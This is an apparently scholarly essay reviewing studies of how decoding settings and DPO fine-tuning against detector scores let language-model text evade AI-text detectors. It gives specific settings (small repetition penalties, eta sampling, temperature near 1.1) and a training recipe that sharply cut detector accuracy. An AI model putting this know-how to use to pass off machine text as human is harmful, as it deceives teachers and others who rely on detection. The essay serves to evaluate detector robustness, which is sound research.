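A repetition penalty depends on the text so far. In the usual formula, which appears in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), z is the raw score of a token that has already occurred and θ is the penalty:

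z′ = z/θ if z > 0, and z′ = z·θ if z < 0

With θ above 1, the score falls in both cases. Common values run from 1.1 to 1.3, but even 1.05 can have a large effect. A token's probability is proportional to e^z, so lowering a score from 20 to 19.05 (20/1.05) multiplies the token's probability by 0.39 relative to tokens that haven't occurred. With θ = 1.2, the factor is 0.04. The penalty also applies to commas and to words like *the*, which any writer of English has to repeat.

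OpenAI's API offers two simpler versions. A frequency penalty α subtracts α from a token's score for each time the token has already appeared, and a presence penalty β subtracts β once if the token has appeared at all. Fishchuk and Braun (2023), in *Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Neural Text Detectors*, found that both penalties lowered three detectors' scores on GPT-3.5 essays, and that lowering the temperature or top-p raised them.

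### Settings chosen for quality

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They wanted text that people would find coherent and varied, and argued that its perplexity should be close to that of human text. They used GPT-2 Large to continue the openings of web pages, generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method, and compared these with the real continuations. The last column below gives the share of passages that ended in a loop, repeating the same phrase at least three times in a row.

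| Method | Perplexity | Zipf exponent | Ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.93 | 0.28% |
| Greedy | 1.50 | 1.00 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 beams | 1.48 | 0.94 | 28.94% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.96 | 0.78% |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.96 | 0.28% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.95 | 0.36% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.93 | 0.22% |

Nucleus sampling came closest to human perplexity, so a perplexity threshold would have done little to distinguish those passages from human writing. By 2019, efforts to generate better prose had already removed most of the gap, though nobody had set out to evade such a threshold.

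Pure sampling matched the human Zipf exponent exactly, although its perplexity was nearly twice that of human text. Beam search came within 0.01 of the human exponent, even though more than a quarter of its passages ended in loops. A Zipf exponent close to the human one is therefore weak evidence that a text resembles human writing, even in its vocabulary.

Holtzman and colleagues doubted that larger models would fix the low perplexity of the most probable text. They suggested that people avoid stating the obvious, so human writing repeatedly uses less probable words that carry information. They also found that each repetition of a phrase makes the model more likely to repeat it again, which explains the loops of repeated text.

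Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, tested whether the settings that please readers also hide a text from machines. They generated large sets of GPT-2 excerpts with three decoding methods and paired them with human web text. For each method, they trained a separate classifier based on the language model BERT, and another that saw only how often each token occurred. University students who had worked through ten examples judged a sample of the same kinds of text. These are the accuracies on excerpts of 192 tokens:

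| Decoding method | Students | BERT | Word counts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 64% | 88% | 79% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.96 | 77% | 81% | 60% |
| Pure sampling | 71% | 79% | 59% |

Top-k text fooled the students most often, but both classifiers detected it most easily. Top-k leaves out improbable words, so it avoids the blunders that readers notice. It also overuses common words, a pattern that readers don't notice but that can be detected by counting words. For the first token of an unprompted text, top-k put 80% of its probability on the 500 most common tokens. In human text and with the other two methods, the same share was spread over at least 1,100 tokens.

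The classifiers didn't transfer well between decoding settings. One trained on top-k text was right 90% of the time on other top-k text but only 44% of the time on pure samples, which is worse than guessing. One trained on nucleus text, which lies between the other two, scored 78% to 81% on all three.

*Mirostat* (Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that sets perplexity directly. The user chooses a target for the average surprisal, and the software samples each word with top-k, measures how surprising it was, and raises or lowers k for the next word to correct the difference. On a small GPT-2 model, surprisal settled at the target within a few tokens and stayed there in long texts. With ordinary top-k and top-p, it tended to drift as the text grew, falling into repetition when k or p was small and rising until the text became incoherent when they were large. The control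 worked well for targets up to about 5 bits, roughly the model's average surprisal without truncation.

Basu and colleagues also had 43 participants rate texts generated at several surprisal targets. Texts averaging 3 bits got the best ratings, and more than half of the raters took them for human writing. In one of the paper's examples, the real human continuation averaged about 5.3 bits. So the texts that readers found most human probably had well below human surprisal, and a perplexity detector would catch them. An evader may need one setting to get past readers and another to get past a detector.

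### Thirty-seven settings on one model

The most thorough test of decoding settings is the 2025 study by Dubois and colleagues. They took 2,000 English texts in 11 domains from *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a large detection benchmark. The base model Llama-3.2-3B then wrote a counterpart to each text from the benchmark's prompts under each of 37 settings: pure sampling, plus six values each for temperature, repetition penalty, top-k, top-p, typical and eta sampling.

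The likelihood detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, had the advantage of scoring the texts with Llama-3.2-3B, the model that wrote them, and its instruction-tuned version. They had no access to the decoding setting.

Dubois and colleagues measured lexical diversity with MTLD, the average number of words a text runs before the share of distinct words in that stretch falls below 0.72. A higher value means more varied vocabulary. The value can exceed the length of the text because the standard calculation extrapolates when the share never falls below that threshold.

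| Setting | Zipf exponent | MTLD | Perplexity | AUROC, Binoculars | AUROC, Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 1.20 | 95 | 14.3 | | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 1.40 | 28 | 2.6 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 1.21 | 70 | 10.4 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Typical 0.3 | 1.23 | 75 | 13.7 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Eta 0.0001 | 1.18 | 93 | 17.4 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 1.10 | 428 | 108 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
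| Temperature 1.3 | 0.91 | 15,265 | 14,476 | 0.002 | 0.17 |

At a temperature of 0.5, the text is so repetitive and predictable that both detectors do well. Eta sampling with ε = 0.0001 gives the closest overall match to human vocabulary. Its MTLD is within about 1% of the human value, and the chance that two words drawn at random from a text are the same is 0.65%, compared with 0.66% for human text. Binoculars falls to 0.77 on this text, which is still well above chance but a serious loss for a detector people might use to accuse someone.

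Matching a single statistic was less effective. Text generated with top-p of 0.9 has almost exactly the human Zipf exponent, but Binoculars still scores 0.97. Text from typical sampling at 0.3 has nearly the human average perplexity, and Binoculars scores 0.90. Binoculars compares each text with a baseline for that same text, so two groups of texts can have equal average perplexity and still get different scores.

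Average perplexity is also unstable. With typical sampling, it is 6.5 at τ = 0.8, 307 at 0.9 and 20 at 0.95, probably because a few very improbable texts dominate the average at 0.9. A setting may therefore match the human average even though most of its texts have perplexities unlike those of human text.

A single Zipf exponent fitted to all the words can also hide two errors that cancel, because it averages them together, much as the errors in rare and middling words cancelled in the three-word example. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted separate exponents to the 2,000 most common words and to all the rest. On a collection of informal forum answers, human texts had exponents of 1.06 and 1.65, while Llama 3's rewrites of the same answers had 0.95 and 1.85. Llama 3 used the common words more evenly but used fewer of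 the rare ones. Rare words were less varied in the machine text of all nine collections, and common words were more evenly used in eight. Changing the temperature did not remove the difference on the three collections tested at 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0.

### Why a small repetition penalty overshoots

With a penalty of 1.05, the generated text has a Zipf exponent of 1.10, close to the human 1.20, but its MTLD is more than four times the human value. Binoculars also ranks the human text as more machine-like in 93 of 100 pairs. The penalty overshoots the human level, and the way Binoculars works explains this ranking.

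Text generated at a low temperature favours the most probable words, so the ratio of observed to expected surprisal that Binoculars computes is low. A repetition penalty raises the ratio. The scoring models apply no such penalty, so they assign a high probability to another *the* or a second mention of the subject wherever ordinary English calls for one, but the generator often produces something else. Observed surprisal then exceeds expected surprisal by more than it does in human writing.

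Dubois and colleagues note that a two-sided threshold would fix the problem for Binoculars. On the same texts, Fast-DetectGPT has an AUROC of 0.44, and its scores for human and machine texts overlap almost completely, so a second threshold wouldn't help much. Whether a setting matches or overshoots human text depends on the score used, since the same penalty roughly matched it on Fast-DetectGPT and overshot it on Binoculars.

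Temperature produces the same reversal over a narrow range. Binoculars scores 0.94 at a temperature of 0.9 and 0.02 at 1.1. The score presumably passes through 0.5 between those temperatures, so an evader using temperature alone would have to set it precisely.

Overshooting also lowers quality. In the samples that Dubois and colleagues print, a temperature of 1.2 turns an abstract about image segmentation into unrelated words and code fragments. The sample with a repetition penalty of 1.05 is mostly grammatical but twice uses the invented word "constraintigraph". They judge that a temperature of 0.9 or a top-p near 1 gives text that could pass for genuine, though they did not test this with readers.

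### What predicts the failure

Dubois and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts how well a detector does at each setting. The table gives each quantity's correlation with the AUROC of the Binoculars detector. A negative correlation means that detection gets worse as the quantity rises.

| Quantity | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the scoring model's predictions | −0.91 | −0.98 |
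| KL divergence between the two scoring models | −0.85 | −0.91 |
| Perplexity of the text | −0.46 | −0.94 |
| Distance between the original and adjusted generator | −0.06 | 0.20 |

The last row shows that the size of the change to the generator's probabilities hardly matters. A top-p of 0.3 changes them drastically, but it pushes the text towards the most predictable words, and detectors work best on predictable text.

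Entropy does best on both measures. One strange word leaves the model in a context unlike its training data, so its next prediction is more spread out and another strange word becomes more likely. Strange words therefore accumulate, which is also why Basu and colleagues saw surprisal rise with length when k or p was large.

Dubois and colleagues attribute the failure partly to disagreement between the two scoring models, which they say the detectors treat as a sign of human writing. The correlation is strong, but the formula for Binoculars doesn't support that explanation on its own. Its denominator equals one model's entropy plus the KL divergence between the models. With everything else fixed, more disagreement makes the denominator larger and the ratio smaller, which should make the text look more machine-written. Disagreement is more likely a symptom of strange prose, where the predictions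 of a base model and its instruction-tuned version differ more than they do on ordinary prose. The observed surprisal rises even faster than the denominator on such text, so the ratio goes up.

They also conclude, correctly, that perplexity is not the best predictor, but its linear correlation is weak largely because average perplexities range from under 3 to over 14,000, so a few extreme settings dominate the calculation. In rank correlation, perplexity predicts almost as well as entropy. Binoculars corrects for how predictable the topic is, but its failures still follow the text's overall predictability quite closely.

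Dubois and colleagues tried to account for the unknown decoding setting by replacing the main scoring model with an equal mixture of all its adjusted versions. Binoculars improved only from 0.77 to 0.80 on the eta-sampled text and from 0.07 to 0.10 with the repetition penalty of 1.05, which suggests that not knowing the setting is only part of the problem. DNA-GPT, a detector that has a model rewrite part of a text and counts the phrases that recur, also did poorly on these texts. It scored 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5, but 0.42 on the eta-sampled text and 0.21 with the penalty, though Dubois and colleagues used it outside the conditions its developers intended.

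### A trained detector on the same texts

A trained classifier may still detect text that a likelihood detector misses. Dubois and colleagues trained classifiers based on the language model RoBERTa, each on text from one setting, and tested them on all the others. As in Ippolito's experiment, classifiers transferred poorly between settings that make text less diverse than human writing and settings that make it more diverse. A classifier trained on text generated with a repetition penalty was 57% accurate on low-temperature text, and one trained on top-p text was 65% accurate on text generated with a repetition penalty. Settings close to human diversity produced better training data. Training on a mixture of only those settings gave an average accuracy of 94%, although accuracy fell to 80% on the nonsense generated at a temperature of 1.3.

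Training a classifier on a mixture of all the settings brought its accuracy to about 95% or more on every setting, including the eta-sampled text. A likelihood detector relies on machine text lying on one side of human text. A classifier trained on examples from both sides can learn a region for human writing and flag whatever falls outside it.

On a test set with equal numbers of human and machine texts, that 95% means the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by about 0.9. By the bound in the previous section, the total variation distance between the two groups must be at least about 0.9. So even the setting that matched human vocabulary most closely, out of 37, produced text that was still far from these human texts as a whole.

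However, the classifier had learned to recognise the particular sources of those human texts. When Dubois and colleagues changed only the human articles in the test data, replacing BBC news with news from another collection, average accuracy fell to 72%. If half of the test texts were human and the detector still caught nearly all the machine texts, it must have flagged roughly half of the new human articles as machine-written. Dubois and colleagues conclude that the classifier had mostly overfitted its human training data. The 95% may therefore partly reflect a difference between one set of websites and all other text.

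The study generated English text with one small base model, whereas most people get machine text from much larger chat assistants. Dubois and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over to other models and languages, but they tested only one trained architecture and two main likelihood detectors. The exact settings at which detection fails are almost certainly specific to Llama-3.2-3B.

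### Other generators

Dugan and colleagues had already found in 2024 that decoding settings affect detection much more broadly, across 11 generators and 12 detectors, four of them commercial. They used greedy decoding and pure sampling, each with and without a repetition penalty of 1.2 where the model allowed one, and set each detector to flag 5% of human texts where possible. The penalty lowered accuracy with both decoding methods, by up to 38 points. Greedy text was easier to detect than sampled text.

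On news articles, the best and worst combinations for the same detector were very far apart:

| Detector | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 100%, GPT-4, greedy | 0.1%, Mistral, sampling with penalty |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100%, GPT-4, greedy | 0%, MPT, sampling with penalty |
| Originality (commercial) | 100%, ChatGPT, sampling | 14%, MPT, greedy with penalty |
| RADAR (trained) | 100%, GPT-2, greedy | 40.3%, Mistral, sampling with penalty |

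The best and worst cases use different generators as well as different settings, so the penalty doesn't account for the whole drop. Mistral and MPT are also base models here, and base models were harder to detect in general. Still, if the machine texts had only matched human ones, Binoculars would have flagged about 5% of them, the same share as of human texts. It flagged only 0.1%, so the texts had overshot, as did those of Dubois and colleagues a year later with a much smaller penalty.

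Detection can also drop when no penalty is applied. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* reports that, on news text from Gemma-7B, average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.88 at a temperature of 0.7, 0.67 with a top-p of 0.96 and 0.56 with a top-k of 40. On stories by the newer GPT-5-chat, the AUROC was 0.67 at the same temperature and 0.57 with the same top-p. This drop was smaller because the detector was already weak on GPT-5-chat at a temperature of 0.7.

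Penalties still affect the detection of text from recent models. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tested GPT-5 on scientific abstracts and found that existing detectors got noticeably worse as the frequency penalty rose. The paper's own detectors stayed relatively stable. They use the shape of the probability distribution at each position as well as the probability of the chosen token. Like the mixed training of RoBERTa, this suggests that the penalty makes particular scores less effective but leaves other evidence intact.

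### Words that truncation rules out

Truncation leaves a more basic trace, because it prevents the model from generating some texts at all. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) ran human fiction, encyclopedia articles and news through five open models and counted how often a given truncation rule would have removed the token the writer used next.

| Rule | Human tokens it would exclude |
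|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.8% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 8.8% |
| Typical, τ = 0.9 | 8.8% |
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | 5.3% |

If exclusions were independent, a human text of 100 tokens would have only about a one in 5,000 chance of staying entirely within the top 50. Real exclusions tend to depend on one another, so the true chance may be higher, but a long human text will nearly always contain a token that such a generator could not have produced. One such token makes g(x) in the likelihood ratio zero, which rules out that generator as the source. Using this for detection requires information about the model, the rule and the prompt that is rarely available.

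Holtzman and colleagues had run into the same effect while measuring quality. They wanted to score each decoding method by how well a classifier could separate its output from human text, using the model's probability for the text and people's ratings of how typical it was. People preferred the output of top-k and nucleus sampling, but both methods scored close to zero, the worst possible result, because the probability alone was enough to identify the text. Holtzman and colleagues had to mix some of the original distribution back in to make the comparison meaningful.

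In a separate test with three GPT-2 models and k = 10, truncation removed 42% of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, but 12% of those in function words, such as *of* and *the*. When many words would fit, the model spreads its probability across them, so the writer's choice often falls below the cutoff. Eta sampling keeps more of these words because it sets a minimum probability for each token instead of limiting how many tokens can pass. This may be why it came closest to human vocabulary in the tests by Dubois and colleagues, who used an even lower minimum.

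Garcés Arias and colleagues also tested how well classifiers can detect AI-written text using only two simple features, the average log-probability of each text and the variety of its two- to four-word sequences. They generated 1.86 million texts with six open models and 59 settings. Across the settings, the average AUROC was about 0.97. This average is inflated because each classifier was trained on the same setting it was tested on, and the settings included beam search, which is very easy to detect. But a classifier trained only on text from GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, still reached 0.95 on the newer models. A generator that matches the predictability of human text will often fail to match its variety, so using both features can detect text that either one alone might miss.

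Switching from top-p to sampling rules with a probability floor lowered the AUROC for Qwen2-7B by up to 0.14 with one type of classifier and 0.16 with another. The results for GPT-2 XL were mixed, and one floor setting made its text slightly easier to detect. Allowing a generator to choose more of the words people use doesn't guarantee that it will use them where people would.

Some settings matched both features. With contrastive search, which chooses among the top k tokens while avoiding those too similar to the text so far, the AUROC fell as low as 0.53. But readers rated the quality of contrastive search text at an average of 2.30 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.26 for human text.

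## A model trained against a log-probability score

Decoding settings change how software picks tokens from a model's probabilities. Someone who has the model's weights can also change the probabilities themselves, by training the model until its text scores as human on a chosen detector. In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) did this separately for ten detectors, including average log-probability, which is in effect perplexity. They then tested the trained models against held-out detectors, which had not been used in the training. This is the most direct test so far of whether a generator that beats a perplexity score has become more human in other ways.

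The models and detectors are old. Nicks and colleagues first presented the work at a workshop in 2023. Their main generator was Meta's Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, and two of the detectors were classifiers that OpenAI trained in 2019 to recognise GPT-2.

### Preference training and the KL penalty

The training data consists of pairs. The generator continues the same opening twice, the detector scores both continuations, and the one with the more human score becomes the preferred text of the pair. Training then aims at this objective:

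maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is the prompt, y is the text, π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the original. The reward r(x, y) is higher for text that the detector rates as more human. The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the model moves away from the original, and β sets its strength. Without the penalty, the model could get a high reward by writing nonsense that the detector rates as human.

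Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a model can pursue this objective directly from a fixed set of pairs. Their method, DPO, minimises the following loss, where y_w is the preferred text, y_l is the other one and S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)):

loss = −log S( β · log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β · log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

At the start, π equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2. The loss falls as the ratio π/π_ref grows for the preferred text compared with the other text. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect.

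The best possible solution has the form given earlier for matching a statistic, with the reward as the statistic and 1/β as its parameter:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Suppose the reward is the total surprisal of the text under the original model, −log π_ref(y|x). The solution is then π_ref(y|x) raised to the power 1 − 1/β, which is temperature applied to whole texts, with 1/T = 1 − 1/β. With β = 5, T is 1.25. So in theory, training a model against its own log-probability is another way to turn up the temperature, without the distortions of adjusting one token at a time. If β is below 1, the exponent is negative and the solution favours the least probable texts of all. (The β values in the experiments don't convert to temperatures this way, because the pairs record only which text scored higher and not by how much.)

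Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Humanizing the Machine* that some value of β makes the model's average detector score equal the human average. Their result applies only to the detector that supplies the reward.

### Results on held-out detectors

Nicks and colleagues trained Llama-2 against each detector with three strengths of KL penalty. They kept the model that best evaded its target, provided its perplexity on human web text had risen by no more than 1 from the original 8.7. This perplexity measures how well the generator predicts human writing, not how predictable its own output is. The texts were about 120 tokens long, and the likelihood detectors had the advantage of using the original Llama-2 as their scoring model.

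Each column after the second shows six detectors' AUROC on text from a model trained against the detector named in the column's heading. Log rank is the average rank of the text's tokens among the scoring model's predictions. DetectLLM works like DetectGPT but measures how log rank changes when the text is slightly reworded.

| Detector | Original model | Log-probability | Log rank | DetectGPT | DetectLLM | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
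|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Log rank | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| DetectGPT | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| DetectLLM | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
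| Median | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Training against log-probability cut the log-probability detector's AUROC from 0.69 to 0.32. The training overshot, since an AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank human text as more machine-like than the model's text. Reversing the score would therefore give an AUROC of 0.68, almost the original value. The AUROC of log rank, a closely related score, also fell. Of the two RoBERTa classifiers, RoBERTa-base stayed at 0.78 and RoBERTa-large rose from 0.84 to 0.86. The median over all six detectors fell only from 0.80 to 0.74, and part of that drop comes from the targeted detector. Over the five held-out detectors, the median fell from 0.81 to 0.77.

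Training against DetectGPT looks far more damaging, with a reported median of 0.53, although the six values in the column give 0.57. Neither median shows that the four detectors that use token probabilities fell to between 0.47 and 0.59 while RoBERTa-large rose to 0.87.

The same thing happened with every target. For each of the six trained models, at least one held-out detector had an AUROC of 0.83 or more, about as good as the best detector on the original model. In each case, RoBERTa-large, DetectLLM or both reached 0.83.

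### Why so much evidence remains

A generator needs to change very little to match human text on one score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that, when rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a generator with a KL divergence of K from the original can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). If detector scores are also roughly normal, the ideal solution above reaches that limit. An AUROC of 0.69 corresponds to a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations between human and machine texts, so closing the gap takes a KL divergence of about 0.25, in natural-log units, for an entire text.

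By Pinsker's inequality, a change that small moves the generator at most 0.35 in total variation distance. The commercial detector Originality had an AUROC of 0.99 on the original model's text, so that text is at least 0.86 away from human writing. A generator that moved only far enough to match log-probability would therefore still be at least 0.51 away, and the best possible detector would have an AUROC of at least 0.75. The KL penalty is meant to protect text quality, but it also limits how much training can remove the original model's distinctive traits.

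Real training changes a model more than this minimum, and the extra change does not necessarily bring it closer to human writing. All ten trained models predicted human web text less well than the original did. Training against log-probability made the generator's log-probability score more human, but it also raised the model's perplexity on human text from 8.7 to 9.0. Over 120 tokens, that increase makes a typical human text about 6 bits less probable under the trained model, so the likelihood ratio for human text favours a human author by about 6 bits more than it did before training.

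### Which targets transfer to other detectors

Nicks and colleagues noticed that the detectors that were easiest to beat were the least useful to train against. Training against log-probability lowered its AUROC to 0.32, and training against Winston, a commercial detector, lowered Winston's to 0.20, but the median AUROCs across detectors for those two models were 0.74 and 0.78. RoBERTa-large, log rank and Originality only fell to between 0.61 and 0.63, but training against them brought the median down to between 0.60 and 0.65. The researchers suggest that a strong detector uses features that any accurate detector would use, so beating it requires changes that other detectors also respond to, while a weak one depends on something a generator can change easily.

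This fits log-probability well, since a generator can raise its surprisal in many ways that have nothing to do with human style. It is less certain as a general rule. DetectGPT doesn't fit, and the paper leaves it out of the plot. Sapling, another commercial detector, was the hardest to optimise against (0.75 before, 0.74 after), yet training against it hardly affected the median. In *AuthorMist* (2025), a rewriting model trained against Winston got a median AUROC of 0.58 across detectors, so training against Winston doesn't always transfer poorly either.

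Similarity between detectors explains at least as much. The two RoBERTa classifiers fall together, and so do DetectGPT and DetectLLM. Originality, which also uses a RoBERTa-like model, fell from 0.99 to 0.69 on a generator trained only against RoBERTa-large. *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise found that the choice of target detector mattered more than that of training texts. Log rank doesn't fit this pattern, because it is nearly the same measurement as log-probability, but the model trained against it also evaded both RoBERTa classifiers. That model had moved further from the original (perplexity 9.7, against 9.0), which may be part of the reason.

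### Too much optimisation

With a weak enough KL penalty, the text falls apart. Nicks and colleagues show this with three models trained against GPTZero:

| β | Perplexity on human text | GPTZero's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.5 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 29.8 | 0.06 |

One abstract from the last model begins with neuroimaging evidence and switches mid-sentence to two "lost" British Army battalions at Singapore. GPTZero rated this kind of text as more human than real human writing in 94 of 100 comparisons. The exact numbers call for some caution, because the paper's comparison of commercial detectors gives an AUROC of 0.57, not 0.16, for a GPTZero-trained model with the same perplexity of 9.5.

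Researchers had already seen this pattern in models trained to please people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) trained models against an imperfect reward and judged them with a separate, trusted one. As the models' KL divergence from the original grew, the trusted reward first rose and then fell. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with DPO, where quality sometimes peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The 2022 paper also found that a KL penalty, which can keep a model from drifting too far, gave no measurable gain in the trusted reward at a given KL divergence.

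### Did the text get worse?

GPT-4 and human raters disagreed about whether the original Llama-2 wrote better than models trained against RoBERTa-large. GPT-4 was asked to choose the more fluent and coherent text from pairs containing one text from the original and one from a trained model. It preferred the trained model 55% of the time with the strongest penalty, 52% with the middle one and 41% with the weakest. Human raters, given 182 pairs, preferred the original 61% of the time.

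The two tests used different models, since the people judged a generator trained against Originality, so the disagreement may partly reflect the models and not the judges. The human preference is statistically solid but not overwhelming, because the two raters of each pair disagreed 40% of the time. The paper's samples make the raters' view easy to understand. In one, the share of Brigham Young University students seeking alcohol and drug counselling is 0.47% and the national average is "about 1,245.9 times higher", which would be well over 100%. Another follows a San Salvador dateline with a story about Pakistani cricket. Each sentence is fluent enough, which may be why a question about fluency didn't reveal the problem.

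### Essays and stories

To get closer to what a teacher might see, Nicks and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama-2 against RoBERTa-large and had Llama-2 write essays of about 250 tokens. Training on essays cut the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.26. Training on general questions with ChatGPT's answers still cut the AUROC on essays to 0.43, so an evader doesn't need to train separately for each kind of writing.

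For creative writing they used Zephyr, another 7-billion-parameter chat model, against Originality, the strongest commercial detector in their tests:

| Model | AUROC | Texts caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | 89% |
| After one round of training | 0.85 | 32% |
| After two rounds | 0.71 | 23% |

An AUROC of 0.85 still sounds respectable, but a school that tolerated 1% false accusations would have missed two thirds of the machine-written stories.

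Longer texts didn't help much either. Doubling the length raised RoBERTa-large's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.92 on the original Llama-2, but only from 0.63 to 0.67 on a model trained against that detector. This is expected when training has nearly matched AI text to human text on the score a detector uses. The essay, story and length results all come from the detector that supplied the training signal, so they don't show how well a held-out detector would have done on the same texts.

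### Should people stop using detectors?

Nicks and colleagues think robust detection may be unsolvable in practice, because any new detector can become the next training target.

Their results make a strong case against relying on a single known detector. The procedure cost a few hundred dollars and needed only the detector's scores. Keeping a detector private may not protect it, since Originality's performance fell when the model was trained against a public classifier. Most of the other commercial results are weaker evidence, though, because GPTZero (0.57) and Winston (0.53) were already close to guessing on the original model, and Sapling stayed within 0.03 of its starting point whichever detector the model was trained against.

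The broader claim assumes that the evader knows which detector to beat. In the cross-detector table, which covers cases where the evader guesses wrong, the held-out detector always worked about as well as before. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, repeated the experiment with a detector based on writing style, which lost almost no accuracy. I still wouldn't read the table as a guarantee, because a user who gets conflicting answers from two detectors can't tell which to believe, and Nicks and colleagues didn't train a model against several detectors at once.

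Detector companies could also make the training harder by limiting access to trusted users or returning a plain verdict in place of a score. The paper discusses both measures and objects that they would make detectors less useful to honest customers. That is a real drawback, but it doesn't show that protection is impossible. Companies could also retrain the detector on the new texts, though the evidence for this is less encouraging. Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Guerraoui (2023), in *Stochastic Parrots Looking for Stochastic Parrots*, report that an attacker with access to the detector's human reference texts could undermine its training even when all the attacker's outputs were correctly labeled.

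### Which features move

A generator can also learn directly from human texts, without a detector score. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports that Pangram, a newer commercial detector, flagged 97% of the texts from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned ones. In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025), Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues used DPO in this way and then measured how the writing had changed.

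Each training pair matched a human article, marked as preferred, with a machine article with the same headline. The researchers trained two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, on about 7,000 pairs each, separately for BBC news and scientific abstracts. One version used random pairs, and the other used the pairs that differed most on the ten linguistic features that best separated human from machine text.

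The table gives F1 scores for Llama on news, averaged over the human and machine classes. On this balanced test, a detector that gave every text the same label would score 0.33.

| Detector | Original | Random pairs | Pairs chosen by feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| MAGE (trained) | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| RADAR (trained) | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the original Llama's news | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
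| Linear classifier on linguistic features | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Binoculars went from near-perfect to useless. RADAR held up best against random pairs. Pedrotti and colleagues think it helped that RADAR's developers had trained it against a paraphrasing model. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) found that RADAR, unlike two other detectors, doesn't rely on formatting.

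It would be natural to conclude that Llama had learned to write like a BBC journalist. Mostly it hadn't. Pedrotti and colleagues compared the distribution of each feature in human and machine news, using a divergence that is 0 when the two are identical. Some of the features for Llama were:

| Feature | Original | Random pairs | Pairs chosen by feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct words per 100 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
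| Share of proper nouns | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Clause length | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Share of content words | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Word length | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Share of punctuation | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Share of nouns | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Success at evading these detectors was largely unrelated to resemblance to human writing. Lexical diversity and the use of names moved towards the human distribution, but training on random pairs moved 13 of the 18 listed features further from it. Even when the pairs targeted particular features, four of Llama's ten targets ended up further from human news than they started. With the chosen pairs, 15 of Gemma's 18 features moved closer to human values, yet its detection scores on news fell much less than Llama's.

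A joint test of all the linguistic features supports the same conclusion. Pillai's trace, which measures how well a set of features separates two groups and here runs from 0 to 1, was 0.763 for the original Llama, 0.764 after training on random pairs and 0.714 after training on the chosen ones. If the features were roughly normally distributed, a new linear classifier fitted to each set of texts would be right about 96%, 96% and 94% of the time. The old classifier failed because it relied on the old differences. The evidence is also spread across many features, since removing the classifier's ten most important ones lowered its accuracy by only one point.

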